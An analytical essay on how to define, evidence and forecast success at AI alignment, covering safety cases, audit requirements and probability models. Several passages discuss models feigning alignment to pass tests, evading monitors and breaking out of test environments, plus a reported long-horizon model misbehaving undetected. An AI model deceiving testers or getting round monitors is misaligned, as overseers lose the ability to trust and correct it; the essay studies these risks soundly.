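The world is currently avoiding the problem. A company would be handling it if it had a superintelligent agent but could trust it only with mathematics, say, or only inside a very restrictive environment. Avoiding, handling and solving the problem all count as success on safety. People might also get most of the benefits without solving it, for example by using large numbers of fast systems only slightly more capable than people. A deadline for solving alignment therefore assumes that somebody will build superintelligent agents.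 Anyone who doesn't want that could instead set a deadline for avoiding the problem, such as a date for a treaty.

The definition also covers only the first systems that are vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, not the most powerful systems physically possible. Carlsmith thinks people shouldn't try to plan for the most powerful systems now, because the first superintelligent ones could help with that later. If those couldn't find a safe way to go further, he says, that would be bad news, but people working alone would hardly have done better. He also rejects the requirements that a solution last forever and that an AI share people's values perfectly.

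This is a good answer to Hänni because it replaces an endless problem with one step of it. Carlsmith leaves open whether safety comes from an agent's motives or from limits on what it can do, so a company could meet his definition with honest agents and moderate supervision, or with less trustworthy agents and very strict supervision. His definition therefore gives the six problems a common goal without requiring a common solution.

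As a goal with a deadline, though, it still lacks a standard of proof. Carlsmith also accepts the odd consequence that one company could meet the goal and disaster could still follow because a less careful rival lost control of its own system.

### Safety cases for a single training run

Regulators in other industries often ask whether a system is safe for a particular use, rather than whether the technology is safe in general. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the *safety case*, a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Anthropic's definition, taken from the UK's AI Safety Institute, likewise requires a system to be "safe for a given application in a given environment." Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably not achievable, but that a safety case should be clear enough for others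 to check and ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

A simple example shows how such a limit might work. Suppose a developer estimates that a model will try to break out of its test environment in one training run out of 10, that the monitors will miss one attempt in 20, and that the barriers around the environment will fail in one of every 50 attempts the monitors miss. The chance of an undetected escape is then

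1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/10,000

The last number is the most likely to be wrong, because a model clever enough to fool the monitors may also be clever enough to get through the barriers. If the barriers fail in half of the attempts that the monitors miss, the chance rises to one in 400. A safety case is stronger when the weaknesses in its protections are unrelated, because the protections are then unlikely to all fail at once.

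A developer can also argue that a system is safe without showing that it is aligned. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. Only the third depends directly on the system's own alignment.

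OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, applies the idea to training. OpenAI argues that before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, developers should have to produce structured safety documents covering technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of earlier incidents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability brings surprises. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomes the guidelines and says they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that they would be enough.

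The guidelines improve on the condition OpenAI set in August, because a safety case has to state a claim and connect evidence to it. They also shift the question from whether a model is aligned to whether training it is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it relies more on monitoring and isolation, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. A developer could therefore have a good safety case for training a badly misaligned model, which is close to what Carlsmith calls handling the problem. A safety case for releasing the model is harder to make, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

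Who judges the case also matters. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and its own advisory group may examine the decision, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2023 Leike told Filan that auditors must be independent of the company they audit, because people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe.

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a version of this goal for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post, developers would have to show that their safeguards work each time their models reach a new threshold of ability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Tying the deadline to an event rather than a date is a good idea, but OpenAI did not say where the thresholds would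 be or what would count as passing.

### Being aligned and knowing it

A safety case needs evidence, and evidence about alignment is hard to get. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026) distinguishes making a system aligned from telling whether one has succeeded, which it calls the assurance problem. Its author thinks assurance could be much harder, and complains that when companies call a model aligned, they mean only that it seems aligned to them.

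A goal of alignment by 2028 has to require that people have good evidence of alignment by then. If it required only that a system be aligned, somebody could meet it without anyone knowing, and nobody could act on the success. Leike made a similar point when he told Filan that he worried most about a system that was probably aligned, with a few experts still unconvinced and a company losing a billion dollars for every week it waited. He worried less about a system that everyone agreed was unsafe, since nobody would release it.

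Passing tests is good evidence only if a misaligned system would have failed them. Suppose a tester thinks that a model is equally likely to be aligned or to be pretending. An aligned model passes the test 99% of the time, and a pretender, which can often tell that it is in a test, passes 90% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is aligned is

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.52

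The tester has learned almost nothing from the test. If a better test let only 10% of pretenders through, the probability would rise to about 0.91. So a standard of proof has to account for the pretenders' pass rate as well as the model's score.

The Superalignment team planned to estimate this rate by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. Leike wanted to give the models harmless secret goals, such as getting a person to say a certain phrase. However, a model trained to pretend to be aligned may be easier to catch than one that learned to pretend by itself.

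He also proposed measuring what a model notices but doesn't report. The tester takes a good answer, such as a piece of code, and makes a second version with a subtle flaw. One copy of the model learns to tell good versions from flawed ones, while another writes a critique of the answer. If the first copy detects 90% of the flaws and the critiques mention only 60%, the gap of 30 percentage points represents flaws the model could have pointed out but didn't. A small gap is reassuring even on work too difficult for people to judge. Filan objected that the first copy might only learn to spot things that look like flaws to people. Leike agreed that nothing in this setting is certain, but thought that confirming a planted flaw is usually easier than finding an unknown one.

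Recent experience suggests that testing models before release is not enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when the company's staff began to use a model built for long tasks, it behaved badly in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access after improving the model and its monitoring. That is a reasonable way to learn, but if a deadline depends on a fixed set of tests, a model may meet it and still have faults nobody has thought of yet.

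### A vague deadline rewritten

To make the goal "solve alignment by the end of 2028" well-posed, a company could start by naming a system, such as the most capable model that its engineers use on 31 December 2028 for coding tasks of up to eight hours. It could then publish a list of requirements.

| Problem | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inner alignment and robustness | The model exceeds its permissions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | No violation in 30,000 tasks |
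| Honesty | Its records contradict its report of its own work in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | No false report in 3,000 tasks |
| Oversight | Monitors raise an alert within 30 minutes for at least 99% of serious violations | An alert for each of 300 planted violations |

The 3/p rule gives the numbers of tests. OpenAI already aims for the 30-minute limit, according to Help Net Security. Outside auditors would choose the tasks and keep them secret, so the company couldn't train the model to pass. The auditors would also have to show that their methods can pick out models with deliberately hidden faults. If an auditor needed ten minutes to check each of the 30,000 tasks, the first line would take 5,000 hours, or between two and three years of one person's work. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing power could easily afford this.

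The new goal is much smaller than the old one. It doesn't cover superintelligence, the choice of values or conflict between different people's agents. Its honesty test also counts some innocent mistakes as lies. A company could meet the goal and still be far from solving alignment. But on 1 January 2029 everyone could find out whether it had been met, and people who thought it too easy could propose additions.

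Nothing in the list depends on whether the problems are related. A city that hosts the Olympic Games has to finish a stadium, a railway line and a drug-testing laboratory by the opening ceremony. Work on the railway doesn't help the laboratory, but one deadline binds them both. If T₁ to Tₙ are the dates on which people finish the separate problems, they finish the list at

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

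If the deadline is 2028 and a team solves five of six problems that year and the sixth in 2033, it is five years late. That is true however the problems are related, though their relationship does affect how likely a team is to finish on time.

How related the problems are also affects how people should track progress. If one remedy improved everything, a single score could measure progress. If the problems are unrelated, progress on honesty is no evidence of progress on oversight, and each problem needs its own milestones. If some of them compete, the same version of the model has to meet every requirement at once. For example, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its permitted scope in OpenAI's test, but its reasoning became harder to monitor. If a company could submit a different model for each problem, it might meet every requirement without having one model that people should trust.

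## How splitting the problem changes estimates of difficulty

People often express the difficulty of alignment as one number, such as the chance of solving it in time. If alignment is several problems, that number depends on how hard each one is, how many need solving, and whether success on one tends to come with success on the others. Two forecasters who agree on how hard each problem is can therefore disagree widely about the overall chance.

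### Six problems with the same odds

Suppose, for illustration, that people have an 80% chance of solving each of the six problems in time. The chance of solving all six can still vary widely.

| What people need to solve | How the outcomes are linked | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Independent | 26% |
| All six | One shared cause | 52% |
| All six | They stand or fall together | 80% |
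| Three particular problems | Independent | 51% |
| Any one of the six | Independent | Over 99.9% |

The 26% is 0.8⁶, the chance of solving all six problems if each independently has an 80% chance of being solved. If solving one would solve them all, counting them as six adds nothing to the difficulty.

A shared cause could be careful laboratories with plenty of time, or a training method that keeps working as systems become more capable. Suppose there is a 70% chance of such a good state, in which people have a 95% chance of solving each problem, and that otherwise the chance is 45%. Each problem still has an overall chance of 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.8, but the chance of solving all six is now

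0.7 × 0.95⁶ + 0.3 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 0.52

The link between any two problems in this example is weak. Someone who learns that one has been solved should raise their estimate of the chance of solving another from 80% to only 87%. Even so, the link is enough to double the chance of solving all six.

A forecaster doesn't need to know why the outcomes go together. If careful laboratories tend to solve every problem, success on one problem predicts success on the others, even if each needs a different remedy. Training experiments and comparisons between models have found partial links between some kinds of good behaviour. If similar links held among all six problems, the chance of solving all of them would lie somewhere between 26% and 80%.

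If solving one problem makes others harder, the chance of solving all six can fall below 26%. It could even be zero, because six 20% chances of failure add up to 120%, which is enough for at least one problem to go unsolved in every case. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes such a conflict. Restricting the most powerful models to governments and trusted organizations may reduce some dangers from AI, but it could also concentrate power. Distributing AI widely has the opposite effects.

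Which row of the table applies depends on what counts as success. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) comes close to saying that every part of the problem must be solved. Even if researchers learn to make a system try to do what people intend, the method still has to work on powerful systems and cost little enough that a wide range of developers adopt it. Someone also has to detect the systems that remain misaligned and prevent aligned ones from interacting badly. But a bank that runs one system in-house, on a task it can state exactly, might need only inner alignment, robustness and oversight.

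Solving a single problem may be enough to prevent a particular disaster. Fixing any one of four problems would probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But links between the problems make it more likely that everything fails at once, just as links between the protections in a safety case do. The chance that all six problems go unsolved is about 1 in 16,000 if they are independent, but about 1 in 120 with the shared cause.

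The problems are unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose people have a 95% chance of solving each of five problems and a 30% chance of solving the sixth. If they need to solve all six and the outcomes are independent, their chance of success is about 23%. Doubling the chance on the hard problem raises this to 46%, while making the other five certain raises it only to 30%. In a case like this, good news about the easier problems should change the estimate very little.

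### How long the last problem takes

If separate teams work on all six problems at once, and each problem takes five years on average, the whole list will probably take much longer than five years, because it isn't finished until the last problem is solved.

The simplest model is the *exponential distribution*, in which an unsolved problem is equally likely to yield in any year, however long people have already worked on it. With six independent problems open, the first solution takes 5/6 of a year on average. Five are then left, and the next takes 5/5 of a year, then 5/4, and so on. The expected time until the last solution is

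5 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 12.25 years

The last problem alone accounts for five of those years. After five years, each problem has a 63% chance of being finished, but the chance that all six are finished is only 6%. The chance reaches 80% after about eight years for a given problem, and after between 16 and 17 years for all six.

This model probably exaggerates the delay, because research usually builds on earlier work. If each problem were equally likely to take any length of time from zero to ten years, the average would still be five years, but the expected time until the last problem was solved would fall to 8.6 years. If one remedy solved everything, the expected time would be five years in either model.

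Working in parallel may also be impossible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that alignment may take many years of serial research, in which each step can't start until the one before is finished. If all six problems had to be solved one after another, the expected total would be 30 years. Hiring more people or running thousands of automated researchers would help much less with serial work than with six projects that can run at the same time.

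### Listing more ways to fail

The way a forecaster describes alignment can change their estimate of its difficulty, even if the problems themselves stay the same. In *Support Theory*, the psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. For example, people tend to judge "something will spoil the picnic" less likely than "rain, a broken-down car, a forgotten lunch or something else will spoil the picnic", though both describe the same event. Splitting a description into parts like this is called *unpacking*.

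In their theory, *s*(A) is the support for a hypothesis A, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind, and *s*(B) is the support for its alternative. The judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Unpacking A usually increases its support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "alignment will succeed" has a support of 4 and "alignment will fail" has a support of 1, so a forecaster gives failure a 20% chance. A colleague then names the six problems, and the forecaster gives each possible failure a support of 0.5. Failure now has a total support of 3, and its judged probability rises to 3/7, or 43%. Unpacking the ways to succeed would lower the judged probability of failure.

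The higher figure may be the better one, because the list can alert people to risks they had never considered, such as conflict between AI systems. Support theory shows that the two answers are inconsistent, but not which is closer to the truth. Tversky and Koehler also report that people are more inconsistent when they judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, so it might help forecasters to ask how many of 100 similar projects would fail.

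### Multiplying many steps

Splitting success into required steps can make it look less likely than it is. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplied to about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In his diagnosis, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), people forget that the probability of each stage should assume success at all the earlier ones, or they can't imagine that success vividly enough to change their minds. They also overlook other routes to the same result. They prefer middling probabilities, and multiplying enough of them together makes almost any outcome look impossible.

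The example with a shared cause shows how much solving earlier problems raises the chance of solving later ones. The chance of solving the first problem is 80%. If it is solved, the chance for the second is 87%. The chances for the remaining four, each assuming the earlier ones are solved, are 91%, 93%, 94% and 94%. They rise because each success makes it more likely that the world is in the good state. Multiplying all six chances gives the correct 52% chance of solving every problem, while a forecaster who used 80% every time would get 26%.

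Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as an especially bad example of the fallacy. Kaufman replies that each of his probabilities did assume that the earlier steps had gone well, and that he knew of no other likely route to revival. He concedes that it is hard to fully imagine surprising successes, but he thinks listing steps is still better than guessing the total because it makes people notice what has to happen. Businesses routinely do this when estimating how many website visitors will become customers.

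The comparison with businesses is only partly convincing. An online shop can count how many people put a book in their basket and how many of those then pay, so its probabilities already reflect the earlier steps. No similar data exist on how often oversight is solved once inner alignment has been solved.

Both effects can make alignment look harder when it is split into the six problems. Listing six ways to fail makes failure seem likelier, and reading the same list as six things that have to go right makes success seem less likely. Someone who already believes that alignment is many problems may therefore think it is harder than the evidence warrants, while someone who treats it as one problem may not notice that all six have to be solved.

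### Steps to catastrophe and steps to survival

The best-known estimate of this kind splits catastrophe, rather than success, into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would destroy humanity's long-term potential by 2070. He considered systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each probability below assumes the earlier premises are true.

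| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
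| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the total a lot. Raising the first five by ten percentage points and the last to 100% gives 13%, and lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Carlsmith's own low and high values produced totals from about 1% to about 40%. He said people should hold the numbers very lightly.

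He anticipated much of the criticism. He warned that people may underestimate how strongly the premises are correlated, that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, and that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. But he also noted that a short argument can hide necessary steps. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though this is a weak check because he tried to keep his numbers consistent between versions.

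Only the third premise is directly about how hard alignment is. Carlsmith focuses mainly on value specification and inner alignment there, because training selects systems by measurable behaviour without directly controlling their objectives. He also expects monitoring and limits on a system's abilities to help, so the premise involves oversight too.

If a reader split that premise into the six problems, each might have an independent 20% chance of making safe systems much harder to build. If one was enough, the premise's probability would rise from 40% to 74%, and the total from 5% to about 9.5%. So although splitting catastrophe into more required steps lowers the estimate, dividing one of those steps into alternative causes can raise it again.

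In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) instead lists what has to go right for people to avoid ruin, which he considers more than 90% likely within our lifetimes. A leading organization needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organization then has to distinguish real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking to rivals.

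*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's model, in which all six conditions must hold for a catastrophe to happen, with Soares's, in which any one of several conditions can cause it. Logic alone doesn't favour either form. If a catastrophe needs all six premises to be true, people survive when any one is false, so Carlsmith's argument is also a list of six ways to survive. The reliability of each model depends on whether its list is complete and how well its author judges the individual steps.

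Soares knows that he could be making the multiple-stage mistake in reverse. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the ordinary mistake as slightly underestimating the probability of each of many required events, and the reverse as overestimating the probability of each of many alternatives. If six independent dangers each have a 5% chance of causing ruin, the chance that at least one does is 26%, but a forecaster who is more comfortable giving each 20% will get 74%.

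He answers that the steps to survival are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent people are, and that he expects people to handle AI badly. He accepts that listing more steps can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about people's competence. If there were a 10% chance that people would be competent enough to get every step right, the chance of survival would be at least 10% however many steps he listed. He also concedes that good technical solutions might make up for poor coordination, so survival may not require every step.

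This shared cause is general competence rather than a technical core of alignment, so Soares's forecast could be right about how strongly the outcomes are correlated even if each technical problem needed its own solution.

The disagreement with Carlsmith remains after allowing for timing. Without Carlsmith's first two premises, about whether people can build such systems and want to, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%, which is still far from 90%.

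A commenter on Soares's essay, titotal, identified one likely reason. The essay treats it as nearly certain that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without stating this as a premise, whereas Carlsmith gives only a 40% chance that even a trillion dollars' worth of damage would grow into a complete loss of power. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is far from the limit. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human Go play after about three days of playing itself. But nobody can rehearse a takeover the way a Go program can easily practise millions of games. So a large part of the disagreement is about what happens after alignment fails, and defining alignment more precisely wouldn't settle that part.

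### What researchers mean when they call it hard

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 36% called this problem harder than other problems in AI and 21% called it much harder. Most also considered it very important or among the most important in the field, but generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

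This question is about value specification, so someone who thought it easy to tell an AI system what to do, but nearly impossible to check the work of a superhuman one, could truthfully have answered "easier". The answers are also relative to other problems in the field, so a researcher who expected AI to solve all of them within a decade could still have called this one harder than the rest.

Some researchers have since become more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports their views and those of people who think the hardest work is still to come. The last column of the table is a judgement about which problem each person mainly has in mind.

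| Researcher | View | Problem mainly in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research | Current strategies will be enough | Value specification |
| David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency | The chance that AI causes human extinction is 5–8%, down from 40–50% | Oversight |
| Jan Leike, now at Anthropic | Research so far has been "on easy mode" | Oversight |
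| Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic | The crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people | Oversight |
| Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research | A serious international effort could reduce the risk to 7% | Oversight |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | There is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Honesty and oversight |

Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment research. One of his reasons is that language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text. Older game-playing programs, which learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, had no such source. A developer can write "be helpful" and expect a language model to know roughly what that means, which makes value specification easier. He and the researchers in the survey may disagree about this same problem, but the survey is from 2023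 and asked only for a comparison, so it is hard to tell how much they differ.

Part of his disagreement with Leike and Hubinger disappears once the problems are named. All three could accept that a model can understand what people want and that today's methods can work well, but that nobody yet knows how to supervise a system much more capable than its supervisors. Leike thinks researchers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. He called the current period easy because models were not yet truly superhuman, though OpenAI's 722 manuscripts suggest that this has begun to change in mathematics.

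Dalrymple and Greenblatt disagree even though their risk estimates are similar. Dalrymple's 5–8% assumes no further progress on alignment, while Greenblatt's 7% depends on political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Both are considering oversight, and Greenblatt says that basic methods for it have worked better than he expected. But he also expects many things to break down once models are far beyond human ability. They therefore still disagree, although part of the disagreement may come from counting different outcomes, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

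Transformer's reply to Dalrymple is largely about what level of risk is acceptable, since even a 5% chance of extinction could make AI the greatest threat humanity faces. Russell likewise thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to meet the standards people apply to dangers such as nuclear reactors, and won't do so without regulation. Someone could accept Dalrymple's number and still agree with Russell. Amodei's 25% is harder to compare with either, since things could go very badly for reasons other than misalignment.

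Naming the problems does least to resolve the disagreement about whether people can recover from failure. Garriga-Alonso thinks they can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time to learn this way. The attack on Hugging Face, which happened after Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple changed their minds, partly supports each side, because existing safeguards failed but people survived the failure and could study it.

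Whether people can retry each problem affects the overall chance of success more than whether there are three problems or six. In the earlier example, people need to solve all six, the outcomes are independent, and each attempt has an 80% chance of success. With one attempt at each problem, the chance of solving all six is 26%. With three independent attempts at each, the chance of solving a given problem rises to 99.2%, and the chance of solving all six rises to 95%.

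But people try again only if they notice that they have failed. When oversight fails, they may accept flawed work and move on. If they get three attempts at each of the other five problems but only one at oversight, the chance of solving all six falls from 95% to 77%, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from oversight.
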